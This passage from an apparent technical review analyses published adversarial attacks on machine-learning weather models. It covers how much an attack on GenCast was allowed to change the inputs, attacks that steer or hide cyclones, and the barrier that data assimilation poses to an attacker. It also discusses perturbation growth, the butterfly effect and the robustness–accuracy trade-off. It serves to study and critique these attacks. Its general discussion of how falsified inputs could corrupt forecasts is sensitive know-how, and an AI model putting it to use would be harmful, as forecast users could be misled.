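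| Increase in noise needed for an extreme forecast | about 0.08% | about 0.08% | under 0.05% |
| Effect remaining without the search refinements | 89.3% | 93.1% | 54.4% |
| Effect remaining without the new approximation | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| Effect remaining without either | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |
| Chance of detection, new attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |
| Chance of detection, DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
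| Chance of detection, AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |

Within the largest budget, neither of the two older attacks reached the threshold for extreme wind or rain, and only DP-Attacker reached the one for temperature. Testing with only those two would have made GenCast seem much safer than it is.

The thresholds deserve some caution because Imgrund and colleagues averaged them over the whole globe to get one number per variable. Temperature varies little near the equator, so an attack counted as successful there may produce a forecast of heat that the location never experiences. Targets farther from the equator needed somewhat larger perturbations, which the researchers attribute to the uneven spacing of the grid.

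The attacks also hid real events, starting two and a half days before the peak. The altered forecasts removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the target region and moved Hurricane Katrina's landfall away from New Orleans. In Katrina's case the search targeted only wind, but the low-pressure centre moved too. The test on the 2006 European heat wave was less convincing because the altered forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer, which a forecaster would surely have questioned.

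### How large the GenCast alterations were

The budget in these tests allows an increase in noise of 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation, σ. Imgrund and colleagues reason that about 100 satellites feed ECMWF's assimilation, so one satellite accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. Because observation error is usually larger than background error, they set a stricter limit and based it on background error. They estimated σ for each variable by comparing one-step GenCast forecasts with ERA5.

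This wording has two possible meanings. The alteration itself could have a standard deviation ε of 0.25% of σ. Alternatively, the total noise could rise by 0.25% once the attacker has added the alteration. Independent errors combine through their squares, so in the second case

σ² + ε² = (1.0025 σ)², which gives ε ≈ 0.07 σ

The change would then be about 7% of the background error, 28 times as large as in the first case. If σ were 1 K, the typical change would be 0.07 K instead of 0.0025 K.

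The detection rates fit only the larger figure. Among 5 million values, chance alone shifts the measured variance by about 0.06%. An alteration of 0.25% of σ would raise the variance by 0.0006%, far too little for any such test to detect. Yet the test would detect DP-Attacker's temperature alterations 46% of the time, even though that method reaches the temperature threshold, on average, within the budget. With ε at 7% of σ, the variance rises by 0.5%, which the test can detect. (If "noise" here means variance instead of standard deviation, ε is 5% of σ.) The alterations are still small, but calling them 0.25% is misleading. The claim in the paper's abstract that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements is also misleading, because the search may change every value in both input states.

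The budget requires that each variable's alteration have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of at most ε over the globe. The attacker does not have to spread the alteration evenly. If all of it went into 1% of the grid points, the changes there could be ten times larger, around 70% of σ, and the chi-square test would give the same result because it uses only the total.

The larger omission is the off-diagonal entries of B. In the two-temperature example, this budget gives "both warmer" and "one warmer, one cooler" the same size, just as an image budget would. It also doesn't link wind to pressure or temperature to height. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they imposed no strict physical constraints and that a check for physical inconsistencies might expose the attack. They add that natural measurement errors break those constraints too, which is true of raw readings but much less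 true of an analysis computed using B.

The study also includes no physics-based forecast from the altered states, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from GenCast and how much from the atmosphere's real sensitivity. Two-day temperature forecasts are normally off by a degree or two, and that error grows from analysis errors much larger than these alterations. It would be very surprising if the alterations changed the temperature of the real atmosphere by 24.6 °C. Most of that change probably comes from GenCast responding too strongly, but confirming this requires a physics-based forecast from the same altered states.

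### Smoothness, masks and single variables

*Forecasting Fails* constrains its attack on Nvidia's FourCastNet differently, letting the attacker change only chosen variables inside a chosen region. It also penalises values above the highest in a five-day forecast, as well as abrupt jumps between neighbouring points. Without the penalty on jumps, the alteration appeared as an obvious rectangular patch on the map.

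In one test the researchers altered only the temperature 2 m above the ground, across the whole globe, and left the other 19 variables unchanged. The attack worked even though correlated variables such as surface pressure and low-level wind stayed the same. The researchers count this as an achievement, but physically it is the method's weakness, because a real temperature error would come with errors in those variables. In another test they altered temperature only over South America. The forecast there changed but did not come to resemble the target. They suggest this may be because the model mixes information from neighbouring regions as it runs.

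They describe the alterations as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well, at 0.565 times the size of the noise in the global test and 0.105 times in the regional one. The comparison is uneven because the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in standardised units, covers all 20 variables, while the alteration changes only surface temperature. Concentrating the same total in one variable multiplies its typical size there by √20, so the global alteration comes to 0.565 × 0.3 × √20, or about 0.76 standard deviations of surface temperature. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard deviation of 21 K for ERA5 surface temperature, which makes the alteration roughly 16 K. The same calculation for South America gives about 12 K. No analysis is wrong by that much over a continent, let alone everywhere. These results show that FourCastNet's output follows its input,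 but they show little about the effect of small errors.

FABLE is an attack that aims for subtler changes. It uses a wavelet transform to split the data into coarse patterns and fine detail in space and time, and it penalises changes to the coarse patterns more heavily. Deng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, changing the fine detail disturbs a signal's autocorrelation (its resemblance to a shifted copy of itself) no more in the worst case than changing the coarse patterns does. They tested the attack on a version of FourCastNet retrained to forecast a single variable on a coarse grid of 2,048 points, and tried to shift the temperature forecast at chosen places by 9 to 10 K.

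FABLE changed each input value by an average of about 0.009 standard deviations, or 0.2 K, less than half as much as the closest competing attack. But it was less accurate, with a total error within the target area of 3.05 in standardised units, against 0.63 for the competitor. FABLE lets any single value change by up to 2.5 standard deviations, which is more than 50 K, so the alterations stay small almost entirely because of the penalty.

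FABLE's preference for fine detail also conflicts with the error statistics. For two neighbouring points, the wavelet's coarse part is their sum and its detail is their difference (each divided by √2). FABLE favours changing the difference, which in the example with a correlation of 0.9 almost never happens naturally. The conflict is milder on FABLE's own grid, where points near the equator lie some 600 km apart and their errors are less alike, but it would be severe on a 31 km grid. The altered fields resemble the weather in their autocorrelation, but the alterations do not resemble the errors of an analysis. Each attack involves only one variable, so the question of balance does not arise, and Deng and colleagues leave consistency between variables to future work.

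### Steering a cyclone, and forecasts out of reach

Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with FABLE's, attacked predicted tropical cyclone tracks in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*. Their target system runs GraphCast for 38 six-hour steps, or nine and a half days, and passes the forecast to TempestExtremes, a program that finds cyclones by fixed rules. They first altered the finished forecast directly, then looked for a change to GraphCast's two input states that would lead to a similar forecast.

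An attack counted as a success if at least half of the false track's positions lay within 2° of the track that the program found. For ten major cyclones, editing the forecast directly succeeded 75% of the time. Changing GraphCast's input succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 4% for an older attack.

An attacker can draw up a target forecast by hand, but Deng and colleagues point out that GraphCast may be unable to produce it from any permitted input. This problem has no real parallel in image classification, where an attacker usually wants one of a fixed list of labels. In tests on Hurricane Zeta (2020), Deng and colleagues could make the storm vanish from the forecast or move it onto false tracks that lay on average 180 or 240 km from the original. At 480 km the forecast followed the false track for a while and then left it, and at 755 km the program found no cyclone on the false track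 at all. Such a failure may mean that the model is robust, that the search was poor, or that the target was impossible.

The constraints here are loose. Each altered value may move by up to three standard deviations, with smoothing and a penalty on changes far from the two tracks. To check realism, the researchers compared the highest and lowest altered values with those in data from 285 cyclones. They report that wind and sea-level pressure stayed within the observed range and that geopotential slightly exceeded it. In metres, though, the excess is substantial, because the highest altered 500 hPa surface was at about 6,460 m, some 430 m above the highest in the cyclone data. The surface rises about 20 m for each degree the air below it warms, so that air would have to be about 21 K warmer to account for the extra height. The attack changed temperature only at the 500 and 300 hPa levels,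 leaving the temperature of the air underneath unchanged.

Checking that every value falls within its observed range cannot establish that the values are in balance with each other. Strong winds and flat pressure fields are both common, but a state that combines them is unbalanced and will not persist.

### From the grid back to the observations

All four attacks alter the gridded analysis. An outsider would have to go through data assimilation, which restricts the possible alterations far more than any of these budgets. If H is a simple matrix, minimising the cost function J shows how far a change Δo in the observations moves the analysis:

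δ = B Hᵀ (H B Hᵀ + R)⁻¹ Δo

Because B is the first factor in the formula, every change to the analysis is a weighted sum of B's columns and so has B's correlations and balances. Suppose the two neighbouring temperatures from the earlier example are each measured by a thermometer with a typical error of 1 K. To make the analysis 1 K warmer at both points, an attacker must raise each reading by about 1.5 K. Making it 1 K warmer at one point and 1 K cooler at the other requires raising one reading by 11 K and lowering the other by the same amount. Unaltered readings differ from the background by about 1.4 K in this example, so routine quality control, which rejects readings too far from the best estimate, would almost certainly discard both.

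Imgrund and colleagues defend their shortcut by arguing that a polar-orbiting satellite passes over every grid point about twice a day and that their attacker only adds a little noise. But the satellite measures radiation, and someone who falsifies those measurements cannot set each of the roughly 80 values at a grid point independently. Forecasts also restart from fresh observations every few hours, so the attacker would have to keep falsifying data until somebody acted on the false forecast. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that this persistence could help the attacker, since each background carries traces of earlier false data into the next analysis. None of the four studies tested this by running falsified observations through an assimilation system.

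The restriction applies only if observations go through assimilation before they reach the model. Imgrund and colleagues expect learned systems to take over that step, and ECMWF's prototype already forecasts directly from observations. An attacker with access to such a model could compute gradients with respect to individual readings. The natural budget would then come from R, which describes the instruments' errors, and any physical balance in the result would depend on what the network had learned.

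## How perturbations grow in classifiers and in forecast models

Imgrund and colleagues changed each of GenCast's inputs by a small fraction of its normal error. With the largest changes they allowed, the two-day wind forecast at the target rose by an average of 30.7 m/s. Small input changes can also cause large output changes in classifiers. The best-known explanation is that many small effects add up, and meteorologists had worked out much of the same mathematics two decades earlier for another purpose.

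### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its score for an input x is wᵀx, where w is the list of weights, so an alteration η changes the score by wᵀη. If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every input by exactly ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then rises by

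wᵀη = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The effect grows in proportion to n, although no single input ever moves by more than ε.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The score then changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂. If all the weights are the same size, this equals εm√n, so the designed change is √n times as effective as a typical random one. With 150,000 inputs and both ε and m equal to 0.01, the designed change moves the score by 15 and a random one moves it by about 0.04. An AIFS state contains 36 million numbers, so √n is 6,000.

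Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction given by the weights, raised the error rate to 99%. They also tried random noise as a defence. A neural network trained on digits with random changes of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise and 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples. Random noise hardly ever points in the harmful direction, so a network trained on it learns little about that direction.

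Later work described the gap between random and adversarial perturbations more precisely. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 inputs in which a linear classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the adversarial perturbation that changes its prediction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that if an attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions out of d, the necessary perturbation grows by a factor of about √(d/m). An attacker limited to 1% of the directions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as large.

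Data assimilation also rules out most directions, but not at random. The broad, balanced changes that remain are also the ones that tend to grow in a forecast, so the constraint may hinder an attacker less than the formula implies.

Real networks are not linear, but many are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow one linear formula within a small region of inputs and a different one in the next. If the linear account were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many regions between them, and more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The way small effects add up across many input values still explains why a large input makes a model easier to attack, but it doesn't reliably predict how far the output will move.

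Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, measured that movement by treating a network's layers as steps in time. In ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, an adversarial change grew about 747-fold between input and output. This ratio stayed fairly steady when Kent varied the size of the attack by a factor of a thousand, as it would in a linear system. Depth made little difference within the ResNet family, where the average ratio was 781 for ResNet18 and 847 for a version with 152 layers. In simpler, untrained networks, however, the ratio rose from below 1 at two layers to around 100 at 32.

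Part of the 747-fold growth comes from Kent's measure of size, which is the typical change per number. The input is a picture and the output is a list of 101 scores, one for each type of food in the data set. If the pictures had the usual 224 by 224 colour pixels, the network concentrated a change spread over about 150,000 numbers into 101. That alone would raise the typical change per number by a factor of 39, even if the total length of the change (the square root of the summed squares) stayed the same. For pictures of that size, the total length grew only about 19-fold. A large local effect can therefore come from amplification (an increase in total length), from focusing (concentration into fewer numbers), or from both.

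### Singular vectors

A forecast has millions of outputs instead of one score, so a list of weights has to become a matrix. For a small alteration δ₀, one step of the model gives δ₁ ≈ J₁δ₀. Here J₁ is the Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output number responds to each input number. Over a rollout, the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians together:

δₖ ≈ Jₖ ⋯ J₂ J₁ δ₀ = A δ₀

Each Jacobian belongs to the state that the forecast has reached at that step, so A depends on the weather of the day. The growth of the alteration over the whole forecast satisfies

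‖Aδ₀‖² / ‖δ₀‖² = δ₀ᵀAᵀAδ₀ / δ₀ᵀδ₀

This ratio is largest when δ₀ points along v₁, the eigenvector of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalue. This eigenvector is the leading singular vector, and the square root of its eigenvalue, σ₁, is the leading singular value. A perturbation along v₁ becomes σ₁ times as long by the end of the forecast. Each later singular vector is the direction of greatest growth among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

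The linear classifier is the special case in which A has a single row, wᵀ. Its one singular vector points along w and has singular value ‖w‖₂. The adversarial example for that classifier differs from the singular vector only because the attacker must limit the change to each input separately instead of the total length of the perturbation.

The calculations are also closely related. A forecaster can start with any perturbation δ, run it forward through A, run the result backward through Aᵀ, rescale it to its original length, and repeat until it converges to v₁. Since AᵀAδ is the gradient of ½‖Aδ‖², this amounts to projected gradient ascent with a very long step.

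*Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (Winkler and Denhard, 2025) traces the use of singular vectors in weather forecasting to the early 1990s, when forecasters wanted them for perturbing the starting states of ensemble members. A few dozen members cannot sample millions of possible errors, and most random errors do not grow, so an ensemble that starts from random noise may have too little spread. Singular vectors perturb the members in the directions where small errors grow most. The paper cites a 2022 study in which adding singular vectors to the starting states shortened the period of useful predictability by about a day.

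The method takes a lot of work in a physics-based model, because someone has to write and maintain a linear version of the model and a second version that runs the linear one backward. With a neural network, both attackers and forecasters can use the training software to compute the same products automatically.

Singular values measure growth over a fixed period, whereas a Lyapunov exponent averages growth over an indefinitely long one, so one can indicate growth when the other indicates decay. For example, suppose a system has two numbers, a and b, and each step changes a to 0.5a + 4b and b to 0.5b. Raising b by 1 changes a by 4 after one step, by 4 after two and by 3 after three, but by less than 0.1 after ten. Every perturbation eventually dies out, so the Lyapunov exponents are negative, yet the leading singular value for one step is about 4.1. An attack on a two-day forecast exploits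 this kind of short-term growth, and an average error-doubling time is a poor guide to it.

A singular vector also depends on how size is measured, since there is no natural way to combine metres per second with kelvins. Winkler and Denhard use energy as the common unit. Using the background error matrix B instead gives the fastest-growing perturbation among those that resemble real background errors. This is the weather equivalent of a worst-case perturbation within a sensible size limit.

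An attacker usually has a narrower goal than maximizing overall growth, such as strengthening the wind in one city. If the unit vector c selects that wind from the forecast, a small initial perturbation δ₀ changes it by cᵀAδ₀, where A is the linearized forecast model. Among perturbations of a given length, the one along Aᵀc strengthens the wind most, by at most σ₁ times that length, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of A.

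### Random noise and designed alterations in learned models

*Forecasting Fails* reports that FourCastNet's developers added independent Gaussian noise to every input value and found that the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the forecast from the clean input. This is weaker evidence of insensitivity than it seems. In a linear model, the effects of zero-mean noise average out, so the average would stay close to the clean forecast even if the individual forecasts varied widely.

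Winkler and Denhard tracked the size of perturbations in the version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time. Random noise shrank sharply in the first step and took about four days to regain its original size. They also searched for perturbations that grow, using an Arnoldi method, which needs no backward calculation. The method runs the model from a perturbed state, compares the result with the unperturbed forecast, and uses the difference to build the next perturbation. They started from eight patterns of random noise, repeated the cycle 12 times, and extracted singular vectors from the resulting 96 directions. They did this every day from December 2024 to February 2025, for the region north of 35° N.

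These designed patterns grew from the first step. Their temperature changes were mostly near the surface and their wind changes mostly in the jet streams, and the patterns varied with the day's weather. In a global version of the experiment, the patterns faded from the tropics, although nothing in the design excluded that region. But 96 directions are very few for a region described by 13 million numbers, and an attack that uses exact gradients might find faster growth.

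A calculation shows how one model can produce both results. Suppose a state has a million independent directions, and perturbations grow tenfold each day along one of them and halve along the others. Random noise of length 1 has a component of only about 0.001 in the growing direction. After one day the noise has shrunk to a length of about 0.5, while a perturbation along the growing direction that also started at length 1 has grown to 10. The noise returns to its original length after three days, once its growing component has increased a thousandfold. Pangu-Weather's four-day recovery is consistent with this calculation, and Winkler and Denhard saw the noise form patterns much like their singular vectors within two days.

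GraphCast also responds more strongly to some perturbations than to others. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) optimised its starting states and reduced the ten-day error by 77% to 91% for each of 732 start times. On average, the changes formed broad patterns, strongest in the tropics and subtropics, that intensified the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. In later work, they had to penalise fine-grained noise in the altered starting states. GraphCast can damp such noise so quickly in its first step that it hardly affects the forecast error, so minimising that error does little to remove the noise.

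The jet streams are a plausible place for errors to grow. This growth is a fault in a learned model only if it differs from error growth in the atmosphere, or at least in a physics-based model.

### The missing butterfly effect

Researchers have made that comparison for very small errors. In physics-based models, the butterfly effect begins in thunderstorms and other areas of rising, condensing air, where the smallest errors multiply within hours and then spread to larger scales. Halving an already tiny error therefore adds hardly any forecast time.

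In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) took five slightly different starting states from ECMWF's assimilation system and shrank the differences between them to 0.1% of their normal size. They ran six learned or partly learned models from these states, along with ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model. They measured the spread as difference kinetic energy (DKE), the variance of the wind across the five forecasts, at a height of roughly 9 km.

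At its finest resolution, 2.5 km, ICON's DKE rose about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, so the wind differences grew about 300-fold. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such rapid growth. Their spread grew from the start at the slow rate typical of large errors, or shrank slightly at first. Selz and Craig had found the same in a 2023 study of Pangu-Weather alone.

The other four models, GraphCast, FourCastNet, GenCast and NeuralGCM, showed faster early growth because of numerical noise. These models normally run on graphics processors at reduced precision, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny perturbations under study. The extra spread was scattered across the map rather than concentrated where it was raining. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. GraphCast's spread fell to about a fifth of its earlier size,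 and GenCast could not be tested this way because it ran only on graphics processors. Anyone testing a very small perturbation on such a model should first run the unaltered input several times to see how much the forecast varies on its own.

In longer runs, Selz and Craig varied the size of the initial differences from 100% of normal down to 0.1%. In ICON, the early growth rate stayed about the same as the initial differences were reduced to about 10% of normal, then rose as they were reduced further. By the study's measure, this put the limit of predictability at 12 to 13 days. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no sign of a limit, and GraphCast showed one at about 15 days only because of its numerical noise. All the experiments covered the whole globe but used a single start date, with strong thunderstorms over North America.

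These models still amplify errors of ordinary size. After the first two days, DKE doubled in about a day in every model, learned or physics-based. DKE is proportional to the square of the wind differences, so the differences doubled in about two days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) similarly estimates error-doubling times of about 1.5 to 2.3 days across learned weather models. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that a model can lack the butterfly effect and still be chaotic, because its errors grow exponentially at a rate that does not depend on their size. They attribute the missing effect to coarse-graining of the training data. A version of Pangu-Weather with a one-hour step does show rapid growth that depends on the size of the perturbation, but it also produces more fine-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

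In *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, Leung (2026) disagrees that the butterfly effect is missing from these models. In a case study of Typhoon Khanun, which followed a zigzag track in 2023, Pangu-Weather's track forecasts were sensitive to changes in the starting state under certain conditions. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as the butterfly effect. A storm near a fork in its path can respond strongly to a modest change in the surrounding winds without showing the accelerating growth of ever smaller errors that Selz and Craig tested for.

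Chen and colleagues examined four probabilistic models (AIFS ENS, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM). They compared a 50-member ensemble from each, started on the same date as Selz and Craig's forecasts, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At wavelengths of 4,000 km and more, the spread of all four grew realistically. They conclude that such models in general struggle to reproduce the fast early growth at small scales, but the evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At a wavelength of 400 km, its spread began more than ten times too low and did not catch up. The other three began with about as much spread as the atmosphere allows at that scale, so their spread could not grow further.

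The experiment is also a weaker test of the butterfly effect because all the members started from the same state and differed only in the random numbers used inside each model. It shows how the models represent uncertainty, but not how they would respond to a tiny change in that starting state.

### Too insensitive and too sensitive at once

A model can underreact to tiny random errors and overreact to designed ones, because the two kinds of error point in different directions. Tiny errors grow too slowly in learned weather models (the missing butterfly effect), which is good evidence of underreaction. The best evidence so far of overreaction is that the starting states Vonich and Hakim optimised for GraphCast helped Pangu-Weather much less, so part of GraphCast's response was specific to GraphCast.

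The attack on GenCast allows a rough estimate of how much growth a designed perturbation needs. Take one wind value at each of the 65,160 grid points and assume a typical background error of 1 m/s. As the wording of the budget is ambiguous, the alteration may be about 7% of that error or only 0.25%. The total length of the alteration is its typical size times √65,160, or about 255:

- At 7%, the length is 0.07 × 255 ≈ 18 m/s.
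- At 0.25%, the length is 0.0025 × 255 ≈ 0.6 m/s.

The attack changed the wind at its target by about 30 m/s. To produce that change, the larger alteration would have to grow only 1.7-fold in total length over two days, slightly less than an ordinary error does, if nearly all of it ended up in one place. The forecast would then mostly be concentrating the alteration rather than amplifying it. The smaller alteration would have to grow 48-fold, or more than five doublings, in the same time.

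Ordinary forecast errors provide a check on these figures. In the linear approximation, if an alteration of length L moves the target wind by 30.7 m/s, then independent random errors of 1 m/s at every grid point would typically move it by at least 30.7/L m/s. This minimum is 1.7 m/s for the larger alteration, which is a believable error for a two-day wind forecast. For the smaller alteration, it is 48 m/s. If normal errors in the analysis had that effect, GenCast could not forecast wind.

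However, the wind-only estimate leaves out most of what the attacker could change, which is all of the more than 5 million values in each of GenCast's two input states. If each value is measured in units of its own background error, the full alteration has a length of about 221 at 7% and 7.9 at 0.25%. The estimate also assumes that the wind changes at a single grid point, but a storm covers many. If the same change covered a block of five by five points, roughly 500 km across, the necessary growth would be five times as large.

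| What the estimate includes | Growth needed if the alteration is 7% | Growth needed if it is 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wind only, change at one point | 1.7 | 48 |
| Wind only, change at 25 points | 8.6 | 240 |
| All variables in both states, change at one point | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| All variables in both states, change at 25 points | 0.69 | 19 |

The third row shows how a model can be insensitive to random errors but sensitive to designed changes. At 7%, a growth factor of 0.14 means that random errors of full size in all 10 million inputs could move the target wind by as little as 0.14 m/s. A designed alteration with changes one-fourteenth as large moves it by 30.7 m/s because its millions of changes are aligned and add up, as in the linear classifier.

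These figures are rough. A background error of 2 m/s would halve the growth needed in the wind-only rows. Real background errors are correlated, so they are more likely than independent noise to resemble a broad, growing pattern. A change of 30 m/s is also too large for a linear approximation to describe well. Even if the growth were modest, GenCast's response would be correct only if the real atmosphere also focused the same alteration on the same place.

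Published singular values do not yet show whether the growth is excessive. Winkler and Denhard report that somewhat under a third of their 96 singular values exceeded 1 and that the largest was well above the rest, but they plot the values without listing them. Their values are also for a different model, cover one day instead of two, and use energy as the measure of size. A direct test would compute the leading singular vectors of GenCast and of a physics-based model from the same analysis, over the same two days and with the same measure of size. Perturbing each model with the other's singular vectors would then show whether they amplify the same patterns, which equal singular values alone would not show.

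## The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool, but it usually also causes more errors on ordinary pictures. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The answer matters to forecasters because few services would accept worse daily forecasts as protection against a rare attack. Some learned weather models seem to show the opposite pattern, with the least sensitive versions making the best forecasts.

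### A data set on which no classifier can have both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the conflict is unavoidable for a simple artificial data set. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- The feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

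With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the feature x₁ alone gives the right label 95% of the time. Each weak feature alone gives it only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03y, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time but barely affects x₁.

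The theorem covers every possible classifier. If a classifier gets at least a fraction 1 − δ of the unaltered examples right, and the attacker can change each feature by 2η or more, then its accuracy under attack is at most

p / (1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95, the factor in front of δ is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% accuracy on clean data can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy in both cases.

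The factor of 19 comes from inputs in which x₁ is +1 but the weak features point to −1. In clean data, these are nearly all negative examples, from the 5% in which x₁ is wrong. After the attack, 95% of the positive examples look exactly the same. Even with more training data, the classifier could not tell the two groups apart, so any label it gives is wrong for one of them. Labelling these inputs −1 keeps clean accuracy high but misclassifies a group 19 times as large under attack.

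Stutz, Hein and Schiele object in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples by their definition. With the numbers above, the evidence in a typical altered input favours the label −1 by more than a million to one. By the error-region standard, the attack has therefore changed the correct answer, and the accurate classifier is right about the altered input. Tsipras and colleagues use the corrupted-instance standard, which keeps the original label. The input to their classifier does not show whether the world or only the data has changed, and the same is true of a slightly warmer analysis given to a weather model.

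### Well-separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real pictures are not like this data set. They looked for the two most similar training pictures with different labels, measuring difference by the pixel value that differs most. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, that difference is 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual perturbation budget is 0.031. In a subset of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy pictures, it is 0.180 against a budget of 0.005.

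If pictures from different classes always differ by at least 2r, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also withstand any change of less than r by giving each picture the label of the class that contains the nearest example. A picture changed by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class. This argument does not apply to the artificial data set because its normal distributions have no outer limit, so its classes overlap.

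This proves that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it, since building it requires knowing every possible picture in each class. In Yang and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 93.8% accuracy on clean pictures and 0% under a ten-step attack. Adversarial training changed these figures to 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network got about 93% of its training pictures right even under attack, but this combination of accuracy and robustness did not carry over to new pictures. A related training method, combined with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), raised the figures for new pictures to 84.7% and 52.3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the pictures themselves.

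Their argument does not carry over directly to weather, which has no separate classes. Two atmospheric states can be arbitrarily close and still have different correct forecasts. The nearest equivalent is to accept any forecast within some tolerance of the correct one, say 1 K. In the earlier example, a perfect model stays within 1 K for about six and a half days if false readings shift the starting temperature by up to 0.1 K. After that, two real states 0.2 K apart have correct forecasts more than 2 K apart. False readings could make either state look like the one halfway between them, and no single forecast is within 1 K of both correct answers. At long lead times, therefore, no training can make a model robust to false readings by this standard.

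### The cost for image models today

If the trade-off comes only from training methods, better methods should shrink it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image models with ordinary ones. For each image set, the table gives the accuracy of the best ordinary model and of the model that did best under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range on the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

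| Image set | Best ordinary model, clean pictures | Most robust model, clean pictures | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Part of the accuracy gap on clean pictures exists because the best ordinary models have different designs from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. This gap has shrunk over the years but had not disappeared by 2024, the date of the newest robust model in the comparison.

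The method clearly affects the trade-off, as Yang and colleagues argued. On CIFAR-100, the top entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench has 75.2% accuracy on clean pictures and 42.7% under attack. Another entry, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 83.1% and 41.8%, so it gains about eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robustness. The scores under attack are only upper limits on robustness. For the CIFAR-100 model in the table, the leaderboard lists a different attack that lowers the score from 44.8% to 42.3%.

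### When the answer is a number

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the trade-off exactly for linear models. A version with one input shows how it works. Suppose the true relationship is y = 4x, where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model predicts bx. An attacker can shift the reading of x by at most ε, but the real x, and therefore the correct answer, stays the same.

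If the false reading is x + e, the model's error is (4 − b)x − be. The worst choice of e makes the size of this error |4 − b||x| + |b|ε. For b between 0 and 4, the average squared error under attack is

R(b) = (4 − b)² + 2ε√(2/π) · b(4 − b) + ε²b²

The first term is the ordinary error, and the last is the error the attacker could cause in a model that otherwise had none. The middle term arises because the attacker always pushes the prediction further in the direction of its existing error. The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, is the average absolute value of x.

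Lowering b from 4 by a small amount d reduces the last term by about 8ε²d but increases the middle term by about 8 × 0.80 × εd. The change is worthwhile only if ε is greater than 0.80. With a smaller budget, the accurate slope of 4 is also the most robust, and there is no trade-off.

If the errors in the reading are instead random, with standard deviation s, the average squared error is (4 − b)² + s²b². The middle term disappears because a random error is as likely to offset the model's own error as to add to it. The best slope is then 4/(1 + s²), which is below 4 for any amount of noise.

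| Size of the input error (ε or s) | Best slope against the worst-case error | Best slope against random error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| 0.9 | 3.02 | 2.21 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
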